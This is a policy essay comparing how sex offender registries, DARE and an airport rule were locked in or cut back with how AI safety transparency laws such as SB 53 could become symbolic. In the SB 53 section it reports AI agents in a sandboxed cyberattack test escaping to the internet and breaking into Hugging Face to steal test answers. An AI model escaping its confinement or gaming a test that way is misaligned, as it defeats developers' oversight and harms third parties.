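Registries would also have grown without any new laws. If a state adds 1,000 people a year and keeps each of them for ten years, its list levels off at 10,000. If it keeps them for 25 years, the list grows for 25 years and levels off at 25,000, even if the law never changes. Many states set terms of decades or life in the 1990s, so their lists were bound to grow. The national total rose from about 277,000 in 1998 to 614,000 in 2007 and 972,000 in 2024, and an unknown part of that increase came from people accumulating under existing laws.

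Registries grew 50% from 2007 to 2017 in states that met the federal standard and 22% in the rest. The gap is a rough measure of how much growth the wider federal rules added. It could be too high, since the states that chose to comply may have been widening their laws faster anyway. The 22% includes expansions that states made on their own.

Widening a registry avoids the political risk of repealing it. A legislator who adds an offence gets credit at once, and the burden falls mostly on registered people and their families. Widening also makes later cuts harder. Adding 20,000 low-risk people to the list may prevent no offences, but any legislator who later removes them will have to answer for the 20 offences they commit each year.

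### The Supreme Court and a borrowed statistic

The US Constitution forbids legislatures to increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Alaska made people register as sex offenders for crimes that predated its law, and two of them sued. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that registration and online publication were civil regulation, not punishment. In a Connecticut case the same year, the Court held that a state need not give people a hearing on whether they are dangerous before listing them on its public registry.

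These rulings let legislators add duties by category, even for people sentenced decades earlier. Without the rulings, each expansion would have applied mainly to new convictions, and the registries would have grown much more slowly.

The majority in *Smith* called the risk that sex offenders would reoffend "frightening and high". *Frightening and High* (Ira Mark Ellman and Tara Ellman, 2015) traced the phrase to the Court's decision in a prison treatment case the year before, which put the rate at up to 80% for untreated offenders. That figure came from a 1988 Justice Department manual for people who run treatment programmes, which had taken it from a 1986 article in the magazine *Psychology Today*. The article gave no data for the figure, and its co-author ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison. The SMART Office's highest estimate is 24%, after fifteen years.

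Lawyers still cite the phrase, but the error may not have decided the case. The Court gave legislatures wide freedom to judge the danger posed by a whole group, and the correct figures might have satisfied it too. A Pennsylvania case suggests the same. In 2020 the state's supreme court sent a challenge to the registration law back for more evidence on reoffending. In 2024 it upheld the law because the challengers had not shown a "scientific consensus" that sex offenders are no more likely than others to commit further sex crimes. The federal arrest data support the court on this point. Police arrested released sex offenders for new sex crimes about three times as often as other released prisoners. But the court considered only whether the group is riskier, and a registration law can pass that test without reducing the risk.

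Most courts still follow *Smith*, though some have struck down parts of these laws. In 2021, for instance, South Carolina's supreme court ruled against lifetime registration with no way to get off the registry.

### Registrants without allies

Registered people have the strongest reason to want a narrower law but almost no means of getting one. They make up fewer than one in 250 American adults, some of them cannot vote, and anyone who campaigns has to do so publicly as a convicted sex offender. Logan notes that defence lawyers and civil liberties groups have opposed the laws with little success. He explains this with Sunstein's observation that people can easily indulge their fears when the burden falls on others.

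The few failed attempts to widen the laws support this explanation. In 1995 a bill in Montana would have required people to register for consensual sodomy. Protesters compared it to the Nazi registration of gay men, tourists threatened a boycott, and legislators dropped the provision. A similar attempt failed in Kansas in 1996. Several states have also exempted teenagers who had consensual sex with a slightly younger partner, and these teenagers' parents are ordinary voters. Legislators gave way when the people affected had sympathetic allies. But the safety argument was also weakest in these cases, so the allies can't be assumed to be the only reason.

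Patty Wetterling, whose son's name was on the first federal law, now criticises how far the laws have gone. Nobody could plausibly call her indifferent to victims, but she has not been able to get the laws reversed.

### Policy lock-in

Political scientists use the term *lock-in* for the process by which a law creates beneficiaries, routines and expectations that make it hard to repeal, even when legislators would not choose the same law if they were starting again. Paul Pierson, whose work Logan applies to registries, adapted the idea from economists who studied why inferior technologies survive. A system can last because the set-up cost is already spent, people have learned to use it, each part becomes more useful as others join, and everyone plans on it continuing.

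Registries have all of these features. States have built the databases and linked their websites to one national search page. Parents have got used to checking them. Prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate guilty pleas around the duty to register. A change can also outlast its purpose. To meet the federal standard, Nebraska replaced individual risk assessment in 2010 with tiers based on conviction. Two years later it had given up trying to meet the rest of the standard, but it still used the tiers. By then it had also added people who had finished their sentences to its public list.

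The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Court rulings, grant rules and the sponsors' stated beliefs are on record. Politicians' fear of blame is well documented in their own statements, but its effect on their votes is an inference. The influence of vendors and registry staff is little more than a reasonable guess. No one has compared states in a way that would show how much each mechanism contributes.

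Public alarm alone doesn't keep a law in place. From the late 1930s to the 1960s, many states responded to notorious sex crimes by allowing courts to commit "sexual psychopaths" to psychiatric institutions. By the 1970s states had repealed these laws or stopped using them, partly because critics doubted that anyone could predict who was dangerous. By the mid-1980s most of the early police registries also existed in name only. None of these older laws was named after a victim, brought in federal grants or gave the public anything to look up.

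## When popular safety rules have been cut back

The old laws on "sexual psychopaths" show that states can abandon a popular safety rule. Political scientists call this *policy termination*, and most of their work tries to explain why it is so rare. Eugene Bardach (1976), in *Policy Termination as a Political Process*, argued that officials dislike admitting mistakes and that hardly anyone wins votes by ending a programme. He thought termination was more likely when a new government takes over, when people lose faith in the ideas behind the policy, or when reformers reduce the losses of people the change would hurt. Peter deLeon (1978), in *Public Policy Termination*, added legal obstacles and organised resistance from people who depend on the policy. He also ranked single programmes as the easiest thing for governments to end and *functions*, the jobs people expect a government to do at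 all, as the hardest. By that ranking, a state might drop a particular registry rule but would not stop keeping track of people convicted of sex crimes.

### Michigan's fourteen years in court

Michigan opened its sex offender registry in 1995 as a confidential list for the police and put it online a few years later. In 2006 legislators barred registered people from living or working within 1,000 feet of a school. In 2011 they sorted everyone into tiers by offence, which meant lifetime registration for many. They applied the new terms even to people whose crimes were decades old. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a University of Michigan law clinic sued in 2012, arguing that the state had increased people's punishment after the fact.

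A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Smith v. Doe* that registration was not punishment, but that case was about Alaska's milder law, which did not restrict where people lived or make them report in person. Judges deciding whether a civil rule amounts to punishment consider, among other things, whether its burdens are out of proportion to its safety purpose, so research on effectiveness can count. The appeals court found little evidence in the record that Michigan's law achieved its aims. It also cited Prescott and Rockoff for the claim that such laws increase reoffending, but that claim overstates the paper's estimates.

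In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Michigan's appeal over its sex offender registry law. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented the plaintiffs, said in *Decision Means State Legislature Must Repair Failed Registry* that this "effectively" required a new law. But the ruling formally covered only the handful of people who had sued, and legislators left the law as it was. The ACLU then brought a class action for everyone else. In February 2020 a federal judge said the state would have to fix the law or stop enforcing it against people with offences before April 2011, according to WHMI's *Judge rules on Michigan's sex offender registry challenge* (2020).

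The legislature acted only then, and it changed as little as it could. The new law, in force from March 2021, dropped the school zones but kept the tiers and still applied the longer registration periods to people with old offences. A few months later the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *People v Betts* that the 2011 version was unconstitutional when applied to earlier crimes, but the legislature had already replaced that version.

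So the litigation started again, in two sets of courts. In the federal case, filed in February 2022, the state had to hand over the registry data that Hanson and his colleagues later analysed. The judge ruled that the new law could not apply to anyone whose offence came before 1 July 2011. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *What You Need to Know about DOES III*, he rejected the argument that the state must assess each person individually. He also delayed his judgment until 21 July 2025 to give legislators time to amend the law, but they did not. Michigan News Source reported that 30,000 people would come off the registry on that date unless a court or the legislature stepped in. In June, the federal appeals court suspended the part of the judgment that would have removed them. The two sides tried mediation over the summer, but the state withdrew in September.

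The state courts moved in smaller steps. In July 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to two, that putting people on the sex-offender registry for non-sexual crimes was "cruel or unusual punishment". The man in the case had held his wife and two children at gunpoint, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan Supreme Court decision will likely strike hundreds from sex-offender registry* (2024). In December 2025, in *People v Kardasz*, the court considered for the first time whether the 2021 law punishes everyone it covers, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025). It held that the law does, partly because the law "approximates the traditional punishments of shaming and parole", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Justices Waive Away Arguments Against Sex-Offender Law* (2025).

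The man who brought that case lost, because the court did not find the punishment cruel or unusual. But if registration is punishment, the state can't increase it retroactively. Lawyers saw this at once, and Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Post-Kardasz challenges to Michigan’s sex offender registry* (2026) called the decision a "stepping stone". On 9 September 2026 the court followed that reasoning and ordered that the 2021 law could not extend registration to people whose crimes came before 1 July 2011.

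The police acted within two days. About 43,000 people had been registered or required to register, and by 11 September the police had removed more than 20,000 (Dailey, 2026, *Michigan State Police removes tens of thousands from sex offender registry*). On 14 September the public website listed 14,124 people, well below the roughly 23,000 who should have remained, probably because Michigan does not publish everyone it registers. Most people in the lowest tier, for example, appear only in police records.

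The first scandal, in the following weeks, began with a false claim by the prosecutor's office in Eaton County. It posted that the police had removed Larry Nassar, the former US gymnastics doctor notorious for sexually abusing young athletes, from the state's sex offender registry. CBS News reported the office's objection in *Michigan prosecutor objects after Larry Nassar removed from state sex offender registry*. The state police replied that Nassar had never been on the registry. He is in a federal prison in Pennsylvania, and people held outside Michigan don't have to register in the state, according to Arney (2026), in *Nassar not removed from sex offender registry because he wasn’t on it*.

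Legislators fear stories like this, but no legislator had voted for the removals. The director of the state police, James Grady, had already said that his department "did not make this change to the law" and referred objectors to the legislature. Legislators in turn could blame the court.

Two weeks after the order, the state House voted to allow life sentences for more sexual assaults and to set mandatory minimum terms, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Michigan House votes to toughen sexual assault penalties*. The timing is weak evidence that legislators were making up for the shorter registry, since a bill can take much longer than two weeks to prepare. Longer sentences also don't put anyone back on the registry. Legislators cannot simply pass the old duties again, because the order rests on the Constitution. They could try a lighter law for people with old offences, such as a confidential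 police list, and argue that it isn't punishment.

### What the removals could teach researchers

Michigan's registry has undergone a large and sudden change that had nothing to do with how dangerous anyone was, which researchers rarely get to study. Whether a person stayed on the registry depended on the date of the offence, and nobody who offended in June or August 2011 could have known that the date would matter in 2026. The state also applied the 2011 law to people on both sides of the date at the time, so they faced much the same registry when they decided whether to plead guilty.

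An evaluator could therefore compare people who offended just before 1 July 2011 with people who offended just after, as Carr did in North Carolina. But Michigan has registered only about 1,500 people for each year of offending, and by now they are at low risk of reoffending. If 1.5% of those who stay on the registry are convicted of a new sex crime within five years, a study with 1,500 people on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if removal doubled the rate, to 3%.

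Comparing everyone removed with everyone who stayed gives far more statistical power. With 20,000 in each group, researchers could detect a rise from 1.5% to about 1.85%. But people whose crimes were more recent are generally younger and closer to their release, so the groups differ. Researchers would have to compare how each group's rate changed after September 2026, which adds noise and assumes the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. The two designs have opposite weaknesses, so it would be worth doing both.

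Some of the information will be lost unless someone records it now:

- **The registry as it stood on 8 September 2026**, with offence dates, tiers, risk scores and whether each entry was public. The state's January 2023 data from the lawsuit could serve as an earlier baseline.
- **The date on which each person came off**, since the police are still reviewing cases.
- **Deaths and moves to other states**, where Michigan's records would miss a new conviction and another registry might list the person again.
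- **Reports and arrests as well as convictions**, because the registry may affect how easily the police identify a suspect.
- **Jobs and addresses**, to test the claim that coming off the registry helps people to settle.

Convictions for breaking registration rules have to be left out, because these will fall for removed people whatever they do.

The evaluator should also publish the expected number of new crimes before counting any, because otherwise the first few cases will look like proof that the ruling was a mistake. At Michigan's past rates, very roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of people ten to twenty years after release are convicted of a new sex crime each year. Among 20,000 people, that is 40 to 100 convictions a year even if removal has no effect.

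The results would apply to people with old offences, and to the effect of removing them from a registry. Removal may not undo the effects of being listed, because neighbours remember and private websites may keep copies of the old entries. A null result would be weak evidence about how registration affects someone who left prison last month.

### Oregon's ruling lasted a year

Since 2013, Oregon law has sorted registered people into three levels by assessed risk rather than by offence, as many researchers recommend. The parole board assigns the levels, and it has been years behind with people who were already registered.

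In 2024 the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled that the board had to assess the risk a person presents now. Relying on risk at the time of release would ignore the years someone has since spent in the community without reoffending. If risk halves about every five years, as Hanson and his colleagues assume, then someone who has gone fifteen years without an offence has about an eighth of the risk he had at release.

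The evidence supported the court, but in 2025 Oregon's legislature amended the law and reversed the requirement. It could do so because the court had interpreted a statute, which legislators can rewrite, whereas the Michigan judges had relied on the Constitution. The requirement would also have given Oregon's board more work on each case when it was already behind, so administrative convenience may have mattered as much as fear of blame.

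### California and Canada kept the registry and let some people off

California is the clearest case of a legislature choosing to cut back a popular safety law. Since 1947 the state had required everyone on its sex offender registry to register for life, and the list had grown past 100,000 people. A 2017 law, which took effect in 2021, replaced this with three tiers that require registration for ten years, twenty years, or life.

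Support from prosecutors and police made this possible. The Los Angeles County district attorney backed the change, as did the state's Sex Offender Management Board, which had recommended tiers for years. They argued that officers were doing paperwork on people who had not offended in decades when they could have been watching dangerous ones. A legislator who voted yes could therefore say he was helping the police, which is a much better answer to an attack ad than a study of recidivism. Even so, the bill stalled in committee. Its sponsors got it passed in the last days of the session by moving its text into another bill, which had been about bar closing times.

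To come off the list, a person who has served the minimum period has to petition a court, and the prosecutor can object. A judge decides each case, which is slow and puts the burden on people who may not be able to afford a lawyer, but it also means that no single vote removes thousands of names. The tiers have lasted, though they share some of the faults of Michigan's because they depend mostly on the offence. A high risk score can also put someone in the lifetime tier.

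In Canada, the Supreme Court cut back the sex offender registry before Parliament did. Judges could decline to register an offender until 2011, when Parliament made registration automatic for everyone convicted of a listed offence and lifelong for anyone convicted of more than one. The Court struck down both rules in October 2022 in the case of Eugen Ndhlovu. He had pleaded guilty to two sexual assaults at a party, and the sentencing judge thought he was unlikely to reoffend. All nine Supreme Court judges rejected the automatic lifetime term, and five also rejected automatic registration.

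The majority reasoned that registering people who pose no increased risk has no connection to the purpose of helping the police. It also said that after many years the government had little concrete evidence of how much the registry helped. This lack of evidence counted against the government because Canada's constitution requires the state to justify limits on rights. American judges who treat registration as a civil regulation usually put the burden of proof on the challenger.

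The court gave Parliament a year to respond to the ruling on automatic registration, and Parliament passed a new law two days before the deadline. Registration stayed automatic for repeat offenders and for serious offences against children. In other cases, the judge must now order registration unless the offender shows that it would be unconnected with the registry's purpose or grossly disproportionate. The same law also widened the registry by adding offences, and it required more notice of travel.

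### A drug programme and an airport rule

The same question arises outside criminal law, where the people affected are easier to sympathise with. DARE (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) began in Los Angeles in 1983. Uniformed police officers visited schools weekly for about 17 weeks to teach children aged ten or eleven to refuse drugs. At its peak, about three-quarters of American school districts used it.

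Researchers could test DARE far more rigorously than a registry because they could choose at random which schools taught it. Ennett and colleagues pooled eight evaluations in 1994 and found an average effect on drug use of 0.06 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Lynam and colleagues (1999) traced about 1,000 people ten years after their schools in Lexington, Kentucky, had taught either DARE or the usual drug lessons. The two groups used drugs about equally.

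Many districts kept the programme anyway. *Good Reasons for Ignoring Good Evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) found that school and police officials had often not expected it to stop drug use. They valued the friendly contact between officers and children, and they trusted what they had seen themselves. Like supporters of registries who claim a right to know, they could accept the studies and still see no reason to end the programme.

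This changed because, from 1998, the federal Department of Education told districts to spend its drug prevention grants on programmes with research behind them, and DARE did not qualify. In a companion paper, the same three researchers called this "imposed use" of evaluation, because the funding rule left officials little choice but to act on the evidence, whether or not the evidence had persuaded them.

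DARE's organisers announced a new curriculum in 2001. In a large trial of that curriculum, drinking and smoking went up. In 2009 DARE began to switch to *keepin' it REAL*, which other researchers had developed and which had done better in a trial in Arizona middle schools. Critics have since pointed out that this trial provides little evidence about the younger children whom DARE mostly teaches. Trial results led DARE to drop two curricula over about fifteen years, but police officers still teach in schools under the same name.

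The airport rule ended faster. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. From 2006 the US Transportation Security Administration made nearly all passengers take off their shoes for screening. It later exempted young children, people over 75 and travellers who had passed a background check. On 8 July 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the general requirement.

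Noem's stated reasons for ending the shoe rule were better screening technology, the other layers of airport security and shorter waits. She did not say that the rule had never worked. Most European airports had never required everyone to remove their shoes, which had provided some evidence for nearly twenty years that airlines could manage without the rule, but her announcement did not rely on that comparison. The rule burdened everyone who flies, including legislators and journalists, so officials could gain credit by ending it. The agency dropped the rule without a legislative vote and could bring it back just as easily, and the change is too recent to count as lasting.

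### What made the cutbacks possible

Something changed in all six cases, so they can show how cutbacks happen but not how often they happen. Most states have never had a ruling like Michigan's.

In five of the six cases, someone other than an elected legislature acted first: judges in Michigan, Oregon and Canada, a government department that controlled grants in the case of DARE, and a cabinet secretary in the case of the shoe rule. California's legislature acted on its own, with the support of prosecutors and police. This fits the idea that fear of blame is the main obstacle to cutting back these rules. Canada's judges and the federal officials behind the DARE and shoe decisions did not face voters, and support from people the public trusts on crime protected California's legislators. Michigan and Oregon elect their judges, but a judge can say that the law required the ruling.

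The function survived every time, as deLeon's ranking predicts. Michigan still has a registry, airports still screen passengers, and the police still teach children about drugs. Reformers usually offered a replacement that looked at least as protective, such as registry tiers, a newer curriculum or a better scanner. A replacement makes a cutback easier to pass, but it may be no better than the original, and DARE's second curriculum was arguably worse than its first.

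Evidence alone never got a rule cut back. It mattered most where someone was required to consider it. A condition on grants required this for DARE, and courts in Canada and in the first Michigan ruling had to apply a constitutional test of whether a burden fits its purpose. The 2026 Michigan order depended less on research because the main question was whether the state had increased a punishment after the fact, and the answer would have been the same if registries worked well. Oregon's legislators did not have to consider the evidence, so they could set aside the better measure of risk.

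How long a change lasted depended mainly on who had the power to undo it. Oregon's legislature overrode a court's reading of a statute within a year. Parliament could narrow the effect of the Canadian ruling but couldn't restore the old law without overriding the constitution. Michigan's legislators are in a similar position, and the order that binds them was issued only in September 2026.

Bardach also suggested planning for a policy's end when designing it, as legislators do when they write a sunset clause. None of these six rules had a sunset clause.

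## How AI safety rules could become symbolic

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A *transparency rule* requires AI developers to publish or report information but does not specify how safe a system must be. The main American AI safety laws combine the two by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, while letting them decide what goes into it.

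A law that requires AI developers to file documents reduces harm only if somebody learns something from them and acts on it, just as notification laws depend on residents acting on what they are told. If nobody can act, a developer could file everything on time for years without making its systems any safer.

### What the main rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

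- publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, test models against them, reduce the risks and protect their models from theft
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose
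- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

If a large developer breaks these rules or its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches outside assessment but doesn't have to commission any.

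New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The largest developers will have to publish frameworks, follow them and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York's law differs from California's mainly in having a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

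The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission about them, then assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The office can demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

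Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Most of these providers meet the duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they write a safety framework and report to the AI Office on each model. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign still have the legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

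### Who can act on the information

Supporters expect these documents to reduce risk. Customers and investors could use them to avoid careless developers. The Attorney General could punish developers that break their safety promises, which would make those promises more credible. Officials could learn about a new danger early enough to legislate. The table shows who receives each kind of information and which actions no one is required to take.

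| Information | Who receives it | What they can do with it | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: frameworks and model reports | Everyone | Criticise the developer or avoid its products; the Attorney General can sue over a broken framework or a false statement | Judge whether the framework is strict enough |
| California: summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | Read them | Review them or respond to them |
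| California: incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Review them and pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government | Investigate the incident or order a fix |
| New York: similar documents, from January 2027 | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Write more detailed rules and enforce them | Approve a model before its release |
| EU: notifications, documents and model reports | AI Office | Test the model, require changes and fine the provider | Use those powers in a particular case |

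The summaries of internal risk are the weakest part of California's law. They are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't read them. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries, and the clause that lets officials forward reports to the legislature or the federal government doesn't mention them. Yet developers usually use their most capable models internally before anyone else can.

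Employees could fill some of these gaps by reporting what they see, but SB 53's new protections cover only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) traces the narrow definition to late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

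The first serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the usual filters and confined the models to an isolated environment with no internet access. AI agents running on the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

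Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why OpenAI arguably did not have to report the break-in to the state. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds. Three involve actual harm: death, injury or, for the largest disasters, more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents arguably did deceive OpenAI, and the company had not designed the test to provoke a real break-in. But the break-in did little damage, so it is hard to show that it revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

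At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If a model killed dozens of people, the state would hear about it without a reporting law. Officials would learn something new from reports of near misses, but the definition of a reportable incident leaves most of them out. Even when an incident qualifies, the report need only include the date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

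### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

AI safety laws are too new for a full evaluation, but researchers and auditors have evaluated an older AI transparency rule. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may use such a tool only after an independent bias audit, which must be repeated each year, and after giving the required notices. They must also post a summary of the audit.

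The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.5. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer with such a ratio to change anything, but the employer may face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. So an employer whose tool does badly has a reason not to disclose the result.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but nobody could say how many of the rest were breaking the law. If one in ten of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, almost half of the required audits were posted. If half of them did, about 9% were.

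The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's regulations narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important factor, or is used to override other conclusions. A company whose recruiters also read the applications can conclude that its scoring software falls outside the law. It doesn't have to tell anyone, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that is breaking the law.

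The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the audit figures. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years, and staff sent only three of the auditors' 12 test complaint calls to the right place. According to the comptroller's press release, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing.

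Few applicants complain because they rarely know that software has ranked them. A rule that relies on complaints will look as if everyone obeys it when the people affected don't know enough to complain. New York City accepted most of the state audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so enforcement may improve.

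Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, should do better on coverage. Only a few well-known companies train such models, and computing power and revenue are harder to dispute than whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision. Developers still have discretion over what counts as a critical safety incident and how to interpret their own frameworks.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how judges can come to accept the appearance of compliance with a law. *Working Law* (2016) describes how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but gave them little idea of what they had to do. They set up visible structures, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, which Edelman called *symbolic compliance*. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to each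 other as the way to satisfy the law, and judges gradually accepted them as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly.

Edelman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had a complaint procedure. Employers had in effect helped set the standard by which judges assessed them.

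Safety rules can become symbolic without bad faith. A complaint office may protect people, and some of the managers who set up these offices were trying to change their companies. The problem began when judges stopped checking whether the offices worked.

With AI frameworks, the first half of this process happened before there was a law. Developers had already written frameworks voluntarily, and the preamble to SB 53 calls them an "industry best practice". Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. But SB 53 turned these voluntary policies into legal duties by making it unlawful for a developer to break its own framework. Frameworks are also becoming the standard model for legislators elsewhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists laws or bills built around them in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

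A second California law, SB 813, may show whether courts follow Edelman's pattern. It lets the state designate independent verification organisations to audit AI models. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an audit by one of these organisations will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability if someone later sues over harm from a model. Giving audits this weight is reasonable if the organisations test models thoroughly, but if they mainly check that a company has the right documents, judges may again give weight to paperwork.

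### Safetywashing and frameworks that developers write

Safetywashing means presenting something as progress on safety when it is mainly something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which popularized the term, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that more capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore report steady gains in safety just by training larger models. SB 53 lets developers choose their own assessments, so they could meet its reporting duty with such results.

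Making frameworks binding can also weaken them if the law sets no minimum standard, because companies then have a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model with dangerous hacking skills until outside testers have approved its safeguards, and another promises only to apply "appropriate" safeguards. If both release the same risky model without outside approval, only the first has broken the law.

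Whether a company has followed its own safety framework can depend on how the framework is worded. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, against it deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not added them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It also conceded that it has no definitive test for such autonomy and relies on proxies.

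So OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. OpenAI may have always intended that reading, but outsiders can't check. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

Developers can also change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. The public may therefore not see a looser threshold until after a model released under it is on sale. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many developers are quietly retreating from their commitments. Competition may explain this retreat better than the law does, since developers could revise their voluntary policies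 long before SB 53 took effect in 2026.

Frameworks can change what a company does, though. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that the framework was not purely symbolic, but the announcement came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, so embarrassment could have had as much to do with the pause as the framework did.

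International promises leave even more to the companies. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports criticism that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Without a deadline, nobody can say that a signatory is late, and each one decides for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, and a stricter text might have had fewer signatories.

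### Reports to officials and reports to everyone

Prescott and Rockoff estimate that registration with the police reduced reoffending, but that publicity undid most of the gain. Similarly, confidential reports to officials might reduce AI risk more than published ones. The mechanism would be different, because exposure harms registered people in ways that it does not harm companies. But a company that expects competitors, journalists and claimants' lawyers to read its risk assessment has a reason to leave things out. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report its risk assessments but no minimum standard applies to them, it has an incentive to make them less rigorous or skip them. Moses argues that developers' reports on their own models consistently underestimate the threats.

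However, police officers who receive an address can visit, question and arrest people. California has copied the confidentiality of a police list without giving its Office of Emergency Services, or anyone else, comparable power over AI developers. The EU's AI Office comes much closer to having such power, since it can examine a model and require changes.

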